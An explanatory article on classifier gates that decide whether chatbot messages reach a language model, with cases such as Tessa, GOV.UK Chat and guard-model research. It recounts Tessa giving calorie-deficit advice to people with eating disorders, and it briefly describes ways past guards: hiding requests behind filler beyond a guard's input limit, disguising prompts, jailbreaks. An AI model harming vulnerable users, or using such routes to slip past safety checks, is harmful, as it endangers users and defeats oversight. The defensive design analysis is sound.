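# Classifier gates that decide when a language model may generate freely

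## What a classifier gate is and why systems use one

A classifier gate is a chatbot component that sorts each incoming message to determine how the chatbot answers it. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, in this case "safe" or one of several kinds of risk. Messages labeled "safe" go to a large language model, which writes its own answer, a process called open generation. Messages with a risk label usually get a template, which is a reply that people wrote in advance. Developers use gates where a bad answer could do harm, such as in mental health or public services. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, has one.

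A charity might run a chatbot for people worried about their eating. If a user asks how bulimia differs from binge eating disorder, the gate labels the message safe and passes it unchanged to the language model, which writes a few paragraphs that nobody at the charity reviews before the user sees them. If another user asks how few calories a day a person can live on, the gate labels the message a request for diet advice and keeps it from the language model. The software instead sends the text stored for that label word for word, perhaps four sentences from the charity's clinicians with a helpline number.

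Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, write this arrangement as a formula. Let x be the user's message, f the language model and g the gate, which maps every message either to "safe" or to one of K risk categories. The user then receives the reply y:

y = f(x) if g(x) = safe; otherwise y = template(g(x))

In their version the template is always a refusal, but any prewritten text fits the formula. They call the design hard gating because a flag replaces the model's answer altogether. A soft gate only adds advice to the prompt, and some systems pass flagged messages to a less capable fallback model. The gate's decision in the formula depends only on x, so a flagged message gets the template even when the model would have answered it well. Huang and colleagues object to hard gates because a gate tuned more cautiously than the model behind it blocks answers that the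 operator's own rules allow.

Operators accept that drawback because clinicians or lawyers can read every word of a template before any user does. However, a template covers only the questions its writers foresaw. Open generation can respond to anything, but testers can check only a sample of its unlimited possible answers in advance.

Reviewing templates in advance has limits, because a reviewer approves the words and not their fit to the conversation. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, examined 52,129 comments that 2,409 users typed to a scripted chatbot called Tessa. When the script asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves, one wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" When the script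 asked for a small healthy eating goal, another user wrote "Don't eat" and received praise for the hard work. Both replies would look harmless to a reviewer who saw them without the conversation. The team switched to blander wording, which no longer praised the plan to stop eating but, as they acknowledge, did not address it either.

If a gate passes a risky message, the user gets unchecked text on a subject where errors do the most damage, and if it flags a harmless one, the user gets a canned reply to a question that deserved an answer. Tessa's script already contained a small gate, a crisis module triggered by keywords. When one user wrote, about negative talk, "I'm only hurting myself with these conversations", Tessa asked whether they had thought of taking their life. The exchange looped until the user typed "I broke the bot" and left for good. Chan and colleagues still kept the module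 on because it might catch a real crisis.

### Counting a gate's errors

Suppose that the charity's chatbot receives 1,000 messages and that clinicians afterwards label each one by hand. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Gate flags | Gate passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky messages | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Harmless messages | 38 (false alarms) | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

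A miss is a risky message that the gate lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless message that it flags. Recall is the share of risky messages that the gate flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%, and the miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that the gate flags, 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are risky, 40 of 78, or 51%. Nearly half of the people who receive the template therefore did not need it. This happens despite the low false-alarm rate because harmless messages outnumber risky ones by nineteen to one.

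Accuracy is a poor measure when the gate should flag only 5% of messages. This gate labels 95.2% of messages correctly, but a gate that never flagged anything would reach 95%. Researchers therefore often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 62.5% for this gate and zero for the one that never flags.

Most classifiers compute a risk score, usually between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the gate flags the message. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms.

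### From scripts to gated generation

A fully scripted chatbot needs no gate because it doesn't generate its own text. The need arose when developers began to train chatbots on large collections of human conversation, from which the models learned both fluent and offensive language. By 2020 a separate classifier was already a standard remedy. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) at Facebook AI Research compared it with the alternatives, using a 2.7-billion-parameter version of the company's BlenderBot chatbot.

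One gated system ran its classifier on both the user's message and the chatbot's draft reply. If the classifier flagged either as unsafe, the system sent a canned reply instead. One version changed the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. For example, it suggested talking about Cheetos after a user described going to the park to look for things to steal. Another version sent a reply that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say."

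In the main test, the researchers used 180 dialogues in which paid workers had tried to goad chatbots into offensive remarks. Each system wrote the next reply, and three people judged whether it was safe. The researchers also counted how often each system changed the subject in ordinary chat, as a rough measure of false alarms.

| System | Safe replies when provoked | Canned replies in ordinary chat |
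|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot without a gate | 55.0% | none |
| Safety trained into the model | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Safety classifier as a gate | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Gate trained on provoked dialogues as well | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same gate plus a topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Better training data improved both columns at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. Some of the gain came from the researchers collecting the provoked dialogues for training and testing in the same way. People who compared conversations from gated and ungated versions of the chatbot showed no significant preference, except that they liked it less when the topic classifier was its only gate.

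The topic classifier flagged politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sexual or relationship talk. Its threshold was 0.55 for most topics and 0.7 for the sexual ones, which Xu and colleagues chose to avoid interrupting too much ordinary chat. On a small set of conversations about these subjects, its recall was 71% for medical advice. A recall figure applies only to the kind of risk it was measured on. The offensive-language classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the messages in the same set, so it would have been nearly useless as a gate against bad medical advice, even though its precision there was 100%.

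Even the better gates let some bad replies through. The chatbot behind the gate trained on provoked dialogues was asked whether it had a least favourite country, and it answered that it lived in the United States and hated it there.

In August 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, made a successor chatbot available to adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a safety classifier and a keyword list that screened both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either was flagged, the chatbot changed the subject. Intent to self-harm and medical issues such as covid had separate checks, each with its own canned message. This is close to the formula above, in which different risk labels lead to different templates.

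*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports how the classifier performed after the public launch. Paid workers labelled a sample of messages from the first three months, and the deployed classifier scored an F1 of 51.4% on this live data, against 80% to 94% on four standard test sets. The drop overstates the classifier's weakness, because it was already running during those conversations and any unsafe reply in the data was one it had missed. But a classifier retrained on the labelled live data reached 98.4%, while its scores barely changed on three of the four older sets and fell on the other. The older sets were evidently a poor stand-in for what the public typed. The workers judged 0.6% of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones.

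### What a gate is not

The second row of the 2020 table shows the main alternative, which is to train the model itself to avoid unsafe replies. Xu and colleagues ran their classifier over the training conversations and, wherever it flagged a message, replaced the reply the model was to learn with a change of subject. After this training, the model needs no classifier when it runs, so the operator has only one model to run. People who download a publicly released model also can't simply remove this protection, as they could a gate. Yet the same kind of classifier produced a higher share of safe replies as a gate (87.2%) than when used to change the training data (75.6%). Engineers can also retrain a gate without changing the language model, and auditors can count its flags.

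Training methods improved afterwards. In the 2023 experiments, training on canned messages raised a 3-billion-parameter model's share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64.2% to 99.4%. The model then used the canned message too often, so the researchers added examples of safe conversations in which it should not appear. This restored the quality of ordinary chat, and 99.6% of replies in the hostile conversations were still safe. But the same classifier picked out the unsafe training examples and graded the results, so the model may also have learned the classifier's mistakes. Xu and colleagues note that a separate classifier is still used alongside the model in deployment.

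Like a gate, a cost-saving router is a classifier that chooses a path for each query, but it predicts how difficult the query is and sends easy ones to a cheaper model. A router's mistake gives the user a weaker answer or the operator a larger bill, whereas a gate's mistake can expose a vulnerable person to unsafe text. The case of Tessa shows how this can happen.

### Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, paid for the development of Tessa, a chatbot it offered on its website from February 2022. According to Futurism, Tessa's designers had already tested it as a closed system in a six-month clinical trial. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, made what its founder, Michiel Rauws, called a "systems upgrade". It added an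 "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI, so Tessa could now produce replies nobody had written. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had struggled with the illness herself since childhood, tried the chatbot, Tessa. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Focusing on weight loss reinforces the illness in someone with an eating disorder. KSHB's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* recounts a similar exchange, in which the psychologist Alexis Conason told Tessa that she hated her body and it replied by discussing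 healthy and sustainable weight loss. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent in her screenshots. Morris (2023), in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, reported the next day that NEDA had at first publicly conceded only that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information.

The generative feature probably produced the diet advice, though nobody has published proof. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led Tessa's design, reviewed Maxwell's conversation and suspected that a bug or a new feature had allowed "ChatGPT-like functionality". Rauws confirmed that the feature had produced an answer outside NEDA's guidelines earlier in 2023. But he said that an October 2022 complaint, about Tessa urging "healthy" snacks, concerned prewritten text, which Fitzsimmons-Craft denied her team had written. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges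 in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, doubt that Tessa was ever purely rule-based, because the original already used an algorithm to judge the tone of users' messages. That algorithm only chose among prewritten replies, so it could pick a bad one but could not compose a new one. The three researchers also argue, more relevantly to the incident, that nobody can assume trial results for a scripted chatbot still hold after a software upgrade.

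Tessa's known gate was a keyword module that screened for signs of suicide risk, which a question about dieting does not contain. Any other checks Cass had did not stop calorie targets from reaching Maxwell.

*Preventing Another Tessa* (Reddy and Reddy, 2025) proposes a layer of software to fill the gap. It describes Tessa as scripted, not generative, which contradicts Cass's own account. Reddy and Reddy had a language model write 100 test prompts, 50 of them seeking diet advice openly or in disguise, and ran these through several setups built on a small model, Gemma 2. With no safeguards, the system blocked 2 of the 50 risky prompts. Strict instructions in the prompt raised this to 11, and a keyword filter alone blocked 26. A second call to the same model to judge the user's message caught 47 according to the paper's text and all 50 according to its table. Judging the draft answer instead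 caught all 50, and so did a variant that saved a call by having the model write the answer and a safety verdict together.

A perfect score on 50 prompts is limited evidence, because a judge that missed 6% of such prompts would still catch all 50 about one time in twenty. A more serious problem is that Reddy and Reddy publish no false-alarm figures for the 50 harmless prompts, and a gate that flagged every message would also catch all 50 harmful prompts. The gap between the keyword filter and the judges is probably real, since the filter had no pattern for many euphemisms and indirect requests.

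A gate that reads only the user's messages would have had trouble with Maxwell's conversation. Maxwell opened with "How do you support folks with eating disorders?", which any sensible gate would pass. Tessa answered with a list that included "healthy eating habits", Maxwell asked for more detail, and Tessa then gave the weight-loss figures. Of the proposed safeguards, the judge that reads the draft answer and the final scan of that draft for calorie numbers are best placed to catch this.

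## How the gate reads and labels a query

The gate in Huang and colleagues' formula can be anything from a list of forbidden words to a large language model. The choice affects how much computation the system uses and how long users wait, because the gate runs on every message, including the harmless majority. It also affects which messages the gate misclassifies.

### Four kinds of gate

The gates that need the least computation use pattern rules. A rule takes the raw text of a message and returns "match" or "no match". *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that directs queries to different language models, and the software's pattern rules run in under a millisecond. The simplest rules are regular expressions, which specify a sequence of characters, such as text with an @ in the middle and no spaces. Another kind tolerates spelling mistakes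 by comparing overlapping three-letter pieces of the keyword and the message. It divides the number of pieces they share by the total number of different pieces in the two, and by default it reports a match above 0.4. If the whole message is the misspelling "laxatves", it shares four of nine pieces with the keyword "laxatives", so it scores 0.44 and matches.

Pattern rules miss risky messages with unforeseen wording and flag harmless ones that happen to contain a listed phrase, as Tessa's crisis module did.

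The next kind of gate uses embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The gate either compares a message's list with those of stored risky messages, which gives a similarity score, or passes the list to a small classifier, which gives a label. In the software Liu and colleagues built, the methods that need a neural network, including this one, take 10 to 120 milliseconds.

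*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute in India, gives a good example of sorting text with embeddings, although its developers used them to clean training data and not as a gate. They had language models translate harmful prompts, but sometimes a model refused in the target language, and a filter for English refusal phrases let a Swahili refusal through. The developers then used embeddings to compare each translation with 16 stock refusals. Real refusals had similarity scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and genuine translations between 0.40 and 0.61, so a threshold of 0.72 separated them easily.

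Refusals and questions are different kinds of text, so they are easier to tell apart than the queries a gate usually has to classify. For example, a request for a starvation diet and a question about the dangers of one share a subject and many words. Their embeddings may be close together, and a threshold low enough to flag the first may also flag the second.

A guard model, a language model further trained to label text as safe or unsafe, is more likely to tell those two messages apart. It reads the whole message, sometimes with the chatbot's reply, and generates a short label that may include the type of risk. Its typical errors come from its training examples. If nearly every example that mentions suicide is harmful, the model may flag a student's question about suicide statistics.

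The most expensive option is to ask a general language model to choose a route. The model receives the message, written instructions and a list of possible routes, and it returns the name of one. The developer needs no training data and can change the gate by editing the instructions. But each message requires an extra call to a large model, and the model may confuse routes that the instructions don't clearly distinguish. The user's message is also in the same input as the instructions, so a cleverly worded message can interfere with them.

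Operators can combine these methods. The software from Liu and colleagues offers thirteen types of test, runs the ones it needs in parallel and joins their results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, flagging every message that contains the word "calories" would cause the eating disorders charity too many false alarms, so it could flag only those that an embedding classifier does not place among questions about recovery.

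### GOV.UK Chat step by step

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the British government's published guidance. The Government Digital Service (2026), the team behind the GOV.UK website, launched it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May. Two documents describe most of its design. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. It covers a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The Government Digital Service published an engineering post, *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the day after the launch.

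In the 2025 test, the software first used regular expressions to search each question for email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers. If one matched, it rejected the question and told the user. DSIT describes a card number as 16 digits with no letters between them. A rule that matched exactly this pattern would miss a 15-digit American Express number and reject a harmless 16-digit reference number. Regular expressions are also poor at finding names and street addresses, which have no fixed form. Any personal data they missed went to the language model, and DSIT expected a later check to keep it out of the answer.

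A general language model, at that time Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, then chose how to respond. The engineers used tool calling, which lets a developer give a model a list of named actions with descriptions. The model replies with the name of an action instead of prose. In GOV.UK Chat, the actions are response strategies, so the model labels the question by choosing one. It can choose only from the predefined set, but it doesn't follow a fixed sequence of rules to do so.

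In the engineering post, "Hi, how are you?" receives the label "greetings". The other intents the post mentions are requests for advice and genuine questions that GOV.UK content can answer. "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a taxpayer's reference number) is a genuine question, while "Should I become self-employed?" would presumably count as a request for advice. "Can I claim Universal Credit if I leave my job?" could plausibly receive either label, and a router of this kind is most likely to err on such queries. Besides safety, the team uses the router to help people ask clearer questions and to offer a way forward when the chatbot cannot do what they want.

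The Government Digital Service describes these labels as simplified. Its program code is public, but according to the code's introduction, *govuk-chat*, the program also needs a private package of configuration files. The agency's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the team kept the prompts in that package because its tests had shown they would give an attacker a significant advantage, and because they contain inflammatory examples of how the chatbot should not behave. Outsiders therefore cannot read the instructions that separate a request for advice from a genuine question.

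Two further checks, which the team calls guardrails, run before and after the model writes its answer, and each is another call to a language model. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, documentation from April 2026, describes the first as a test for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its instructions. The test takes the user's question and returns a pass or a fail. The software uses embeddings to find relevant passages among roughly 700,000 pieces of guidance, and the language model writes an answer based on those passages.

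The second guardrail compares this draft with a numbered list of rules on topics such as personal data, illegal activity and political rhetoric. If the draft breaks the third and fourth rules, the guardrail returns "True" with the numbers 3 and 4. The user receives the draft only if it passes.

The list of numbers suggests that a single call tests all the rules, a design the team chose two years earlier. The Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024) compares this design with a separate call for each rule, which would have been more transparent but slower and more expensive. The combined prompt did well in tests, though the team recognised that its complexity might cause failures. They adopted it with OpenAI's GPT-4o to meet the deadline for a pilot, and never finished comparing it with a fine-tuned model. They planned to watch false alarms closely but considered misses acceptable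 because the pilot was closed. Every user of the app now has access, so that reasoning no longer holds.

Some details of the 2025 record may be out of date. The language model is the most likely to have changed, because the engineering post mentions only "Anthropic models" and describes plans to evaluate new ones. In the 2025 test, the same model chose the route, wrote the answer and checked it, so replacing it could have altered all three steps. The post does not mention the regular expressions, so it is unclear whether they are still in use. Both the post and the record name Amazon's Titan as the embedding model. But the post mainly describes the work that led to the version tested in 2025, so the version launched in May 2026 may differ even where the two sources agree.

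### From written rules to a trained classifier

GOV.UK Chat puts its rules in the language model's prompt. A developer can instead use written rules to produce training examples for a smaller model. Anthropic developed this method for its own classifiers, which it has not released. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies it to two guard models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that anyone can download.

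The developers call the rules a constitution. It consists of 46 files on what to block and what to allow. Twenty-nine files each cover a harmful subject, such as violence or eating disorders, and the legitimate questions closest to it. The other 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming and daily life. The files contain 2,940 narrow subcategories, and the developers generate examples for each.

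The entry on arson, for example, lists terms that arsonists and fire investigators both use, including "accelerant", "pour pattern" and "ignition point". It also names the harmless subjects that a classifier is most likely to confuse with arson, such as the forensic detection of accelerants. A language model then writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in purpose. An invented pair might be "Which accelerant would leave no pour pattern in my ex's garage?" and "How do investigators recognise an accelerant from its pour pattern?" A classifier that flagged the word "accelerant" would get the second prompt wrong, so training on many such pairs pushes the classifier to rely on the user's purpose.

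The writing model imitates the style of real prompts, because a classifier might otherwise learn to recognise artificial phrasing. The developers also disguise some prompts as role-play or encode them as strings of letters and digits. They apply the same disguises to harmful and harmless prompts, because the classifier can otherwise learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. An early version of the training data included translations of only the harmful prompts, and the resulting classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

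Automatic checks then remove refusals and garbled translations, and another language model rewrites prompts that no longer match their label. The developers keep each prompt, its twin and all their variants together in either the training data or the test data. If a harmful prompt were in the training data and its twin in the test data, the classifier could score well by recognising the topic. The finished collection contains 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subject, and 17% are ordinary.

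The developers train the guard model to generate the correct label for each prompt. There are 75 labels, each of which combines a verdict with a policy area. For a new prompt x, the model selects the label ℓ to which it gives the highest probability:

ℓ*(x) = argmax p(ℓ | x)

Each label has its own threshold, so an operator can flag the most serious risks at a lower score than subjects with many legitimate uses. The software then reduces the label to "safe" or "unsafe". Operators who also keep the policy area can use it to choose between templates.

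Matched pairs are a sensible remedy for keyword errors, but the benchmark scores in *HaloGuard 1.0* don't isolate the pairs' effect, because the competing guard models also differ in their underlying models and other training data. Balancing the languages solved only part of the problem, since the smaller model still flags about two-thirds of safe prompts in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. The method's clearest advantage is that an operator can set the boundary between safe and harmful prompts to suit its own users. A general constitution need not forbid the question "How do I lose a pound a week?", but an eating disorders charity could classify it as harmful and generate examples to match.

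### How much of the conversation the gate receives

A well-trained gate can still fail if it receives too little text. Suppose a user asks the charity's chatbot what volunteers ate in a famous wartime study of starvation. This is a question about history, so the gate passes it and the language model describes the rations. The user then writes, "Could you turn that into a weekly plan for me?" If the gate receives only the second message, its input contains nothing to flag. But the language model receives the whole conversation, in which "that" means a starvation diet, and it may write the plan.

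When a user sends a follow-up message, the gate labels that message alone, while the model answers it using the first message and reply as well. This mismatch can cause false alarms. For example, the gate might flag "How do I kill it?" when the user's previous message was about Japanese knotweed in their garden.

One remedy is to give the gate the earlier messages too, but the longer input takes more computation to process, and an old subject can distort how the gate reads a new question. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's guidance for users, states that the chatbot uses previous messages to interpret each question, and it suggests clearing the chat before a new subject to get more accurate answers. It does not specify whether the guardrails also receive the earlier messages.

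Guard models can also process only a limited amount of text at once. The HaloGuard models were trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens (words or word fragments). If the software cuts off the rest of a longer input, an attacker can hide a request behind pages of harmless filler. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore proposes a sliding window, in which the model labels overlapping stretches of text one by one and flags the whole input if any stretch is unsafe. With windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 512, an input of 10,000 tokens takes 19 passes, and each pass adds a chance of a false alarm.

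The developers expect this method to catch requests that an attacker has spread across a long text. That will work only if enough of the request falls within one window. In the starvation example, the gate could detect the problem only if one window contained both messages.

An input gate has to predict what the language model will write, even when it has the whole conversation, which was the difficulty with Tessa's calorie targets. GOV.UK Chat's second guardrail checks the finished answer instead, but the user has to wait until the model has written all of it. Many chatbots display the text as the model produces it, so the user could already have read the answer before a check at the end.

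In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose checking a reply after every sentence. The software holds each new sentence in a hidden buffer while a guard model examines the user's question and the reply so far. If the estimated probability of harm is below a threshold, the sentence appears on the screen; otherwise, the software can stop the reply. The language model writes the next sentence during the check, so the user rarely notices a delay. Checking after every token could catch harm sooner, but it would require far more calls to the guard model, which would often have to judge half-finished phrases.

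A guard model needs special training for this task, because an unfinished reply may not yet contain the content that makes it unsafe. Yu and colleagues first trained their model on complete replies only. It caught 61% of unsafe replies in the public benchmark WildGuardTest within the first two sentences. They then added partial replies to the training data, many of which ended near the first unsafe sentence, and the figure rose to 89%. Across five benchmarks, including one of their own, the final model caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point before the end.

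The researchers estimated the delay by replaying replies at different speeds. An average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. When the checks ran while the model wrote, the delay was only the 36 milliseconds for the last check, at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second. At that speed the model needs 62.5 milliseconds to write the next ten tokens, so the check finishes first. At 320 tokens per second the checks fell behind, and the delay rose to 102.5 milliseconds.

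On the researchers' own benchmark, where the replies include the model's written reasoning, the guard model flagged 55% of unsafe replies at the first sentence and 90% by the second. A flag at the second sentence is soon enough if the first is a harmless introduction, but too late if the first contains a calorie target, because the software cannot take back a sentence that the user has already read.

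## Where a flagged query goes

When a gate flags a message, the operator has four main options for the reply: a fixed refusal, a verified answer from a store of approved texts, an answer from a less capable fallback model, or an answer from the main model with a warning added to its prompt. The choice determines what the user loses when the gate flags a message by mistake.

Suppose a nursing student asks the eating disorders charity's chatbot why doctors increase a starved patient's food slowly, and the gate wrongly flags this as a request for diet advice. If the chatbot refused, the student would learn nothing. A store of verified answers might return an accurate text about regular meals that doesn't answer the question. A fallback model would probably answer well enough, since the explanation is in any nursing textbook. With a soft gate, the main model would answer, perhaps with a needless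 caution about restricting food.

| Destination | What the user gets | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | A prewritten text that declines to answer | No answer to a harmless question | An unchecked answer to a risky question |
| Verified answer | A stored text from a trusted source | A stock answer that may not fit the question | An unchecked answer where an approved one may have existed |
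| Fallback model | A new answer from a weaker model | A somewhat worse answer | The strongest model's help with a dangerous task |
| Soft gate | The main model's answer, written after a warning | A longer wait and perhaps an overcautious answer | The main model's answer without the warning |

A missed query reaches the main model whichever destination the operator has chosen, so the destination affects misses only indirectly. If the destination keeps false alarms from disrupting users much, the operator can use a more cautious gate, which misses fewer queries. But every destination except a refusal can also fail after a correct flag. The store may return the wrong text, the fallback model may be capable of the same harm, and the main model may fail to follow the warning.

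### Verified answers

Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChat*, describe software for building chatbots that give only approved answers. The developer supplies a spreadsheet of questions and answers, with the source of each. A paraphrasing model rewords every question in several ways, and the software uses these variants to learn which stored question a user's message matches. In the formal description, the chatbot returns the stored answer to question q for a user's message u only if

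δ(u, q) ≤ ε

where δ is the distance between the two texts and ε is the largest distance the developer accepts. The chatbot can shorten a long answer, but only by extracting text from the approved version, so the user can trace every answer to its source.

The developer also lists questions the chatbot should avoid, such as "Whom should I vote for?" For each, the chatbot picks a reply at random from a set with fixed probabilities. It may decline, suggest a different question or send a joke such as a winking emoji. The developer has to choose the set to suit the subject, because a joke that might amuse a voter would be a terrible reply to someone in distress.

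The researchers tested the design with a chatbot for voters in South Carolina before the 2024 election. Its store held 41 questions and answers from the state election commission and the League of Women Voters, a nonprofit. In 47 survey responses from a university in the state, people rated the accuracy of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5. The average ratings for four questions from the store were between 3.92 and 4.34. When people asked a question of their own, the average fell to 3.19. One would expect a drop, since the store held only 41 answers. Respondents did not have to check the answers, so the ratings record their impressions of accuracy.

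The respondents also rated how well the stored questions matched what they wanted to know, and the averages were only 3.06 to 3.26. Earlier focus groups with older voters help explain this. The voters wanted to know about procedures, polling places, dates, candidates and ballot issues, but the official question lists of South Carolina and Mississippi covered only procedures, and a store built from such lists has the same gaps. A store does, however, treat users alike. Srivastava and colleagues had previously built a personal finance chatbot with the same software, and its answers did not vary with the user's name, whereas ChatGPT and Google's Bard added different information depending on the race and gender that the name implied.

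Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGenChat*, combine such a store with open generation in a chatbot about HIV. The store contains 47 questions and answers from UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV and AIDS. For each new question, a small version of Meta's Llama 3 receives the two most similar stored questions with their answers and drafts a reply. The software then decides whether to use the draft or turn to the store:

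1. If the estimated risk of the question is above 0.8, the software uses the store.
2. It also uses the store until the store has handled at least 15 questions, because it needs approved answers with which to compare the model's.
3. It then combines the model's confidence in the draft, the similarity of its past answers to approved ones, and the risk of the question and draft together. Unless the combined score is above 0.5, it uses the store.
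4. If an approved answer to the question exists, the draft's similarity to it must be above 0.6. Otherwise the user gets the approved answer.

If the fourth step has no approved answer to compare with the draft, the software assumes that the draft is correct because the model has done well before. Questions that UNAIDS never answered therefore get the least checking. The comparison itself is also weak because it uses embeddings, which can be close for texts that disagree. For example, UNAIDS states that people living with HIV never use pre-exposure prophylaxis, a treatment that prevents infection. A draft that recommended it to them could differ from the approved answer by only a word or two and still pass.

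The risk estimate comes from a keyword list. The word "medication" makes a question high-risk, and "die" puts it in the highest category. Everything else except greetings and farewells counts as limited risk. That includes "Can I stop my pills now that I feel well?", though a wrong answer could do serious harm. Aydin and colleagues say the keyword approach is intentionally simple and plan to improve it.

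They also tested whether a guard model, IBM's Granite Guardian, could assess risk in this domain by giving it the 47 UNAIDS questions, both alone and with their answers. It flagged two of the questions alone and three of the question-answer pairs, although all of this is public health advice. One question it flagged both ways was whether two people with HIV can safely have unprotected sex only with each other. The researchers concluded that applying the guard model naively in a specialised domain may not be viable.

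A false alarm on one of the 47 questions would do little harm, because the flag sends the user to the store, which holds the answer UNAIDS wrote for that question. False alarms matter only for questions outside the store. Nobody knows how common those false alarms are, because Aydin and colleagues have not yet tested the chatbot with users.

### Grading the risk

A gate with more than two labels can send queries to several destinations. *A Proprietary Model-Based Safety Response Framework for AI Agents* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-level scheme from Beijing Caizhi Tech. Its classifier was trained on 17,000 hand-labelled queries, most of them in Chinese.

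| Level | Meaning | Example | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No risk | Which documents does a patent application need? | The model answers |
| Conditionally safe | A sensitive subject or a false premise | Summarise a named official's contributions while in office | An answer under conditions, such as an identity check or a corrected premise |
| Focused attention | A subject without scientific or social consensus | How did the Opium Wars help and harm China's progress? | A person replies, or the software answers from a knowledge base |
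| Unsafe | Illegal, malicious or severely biased content | My new car shakes at only 190 km/h. Can I return it? | An answer from the knowledge base, or a refusal if the subject is also sensitive |

The driver's question presumably counts as unsafe because the driver admits to speeding. Refusing to answer would be absurd, and the scheme allows a sourced answer about returning the car. The levels also reflect where the company operates. When Li and colleagues grade replies, they count content "inconsistent with mainstream values" as a safety risk, so an operator elsewhere would need to draw the boundaries differently.

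The classifier flagged 99.3% of 4,050 risky queries, compared with 92.5% for Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba. But this test merged the three risky levels into one, so the classifier would have scored the same even if it had confused them. The test also contained no harmless queries, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and the answers were graded using the company's own model.

One of the paper's examples shows why the level matters. A user writes that a company often withholds their 14-year-old cousin's wages and asks how he can recover them. Li and colleagues first place this query under "conditionally safe", but then praise their classifier for correctly labelling it "unsafe". The two labels are equivalent for recall, but the wrong one could mean the user gets a refusal instead of help with the unpaid wages.

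### Fallback to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra classifiers in front of it. According to Anthropic's launch post, these classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the flagged requests, and users are told when this happens.

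The company argued that this is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In its early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, but this figure does not measure how many of the flags were false alarms.

Fallback relies on the weaker model being unable to do the dangerous task. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. This can work for advanced cyberattacks, where only the newest models have the dangerous capability. It fails for the eating disorders charity, because even a small, old model can write a starvation diet. The charity would have to choose a cautious fallback model rather than just a weaker one.

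Where the condition does hold, false alarms do little enough harm that the gate can be very broad. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and it acknowledged that harmless requests would sometimes trigger the classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company later narrowed the biology gate, and that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

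Even a much better classifier would raise some false alarms, because a security engineer and a criminal may send exactly the same request for help with a software vulnerability. Anthropic addresses this by vetting users. Its vetted cybersecurity partners can use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers, and the company planned a similar programme for biologists.

Where a flagged query goes also depends on how people reach the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, explains that the company's websites and apps switch to Opus automatically. The main programming interface for Fable 5 instead blocks the request by default and returns a code for the reason. Software developers can opt in to the fallback or write their own. Until they do, their users face a hard gate and get no answer when the classifier flags a query by mistake.

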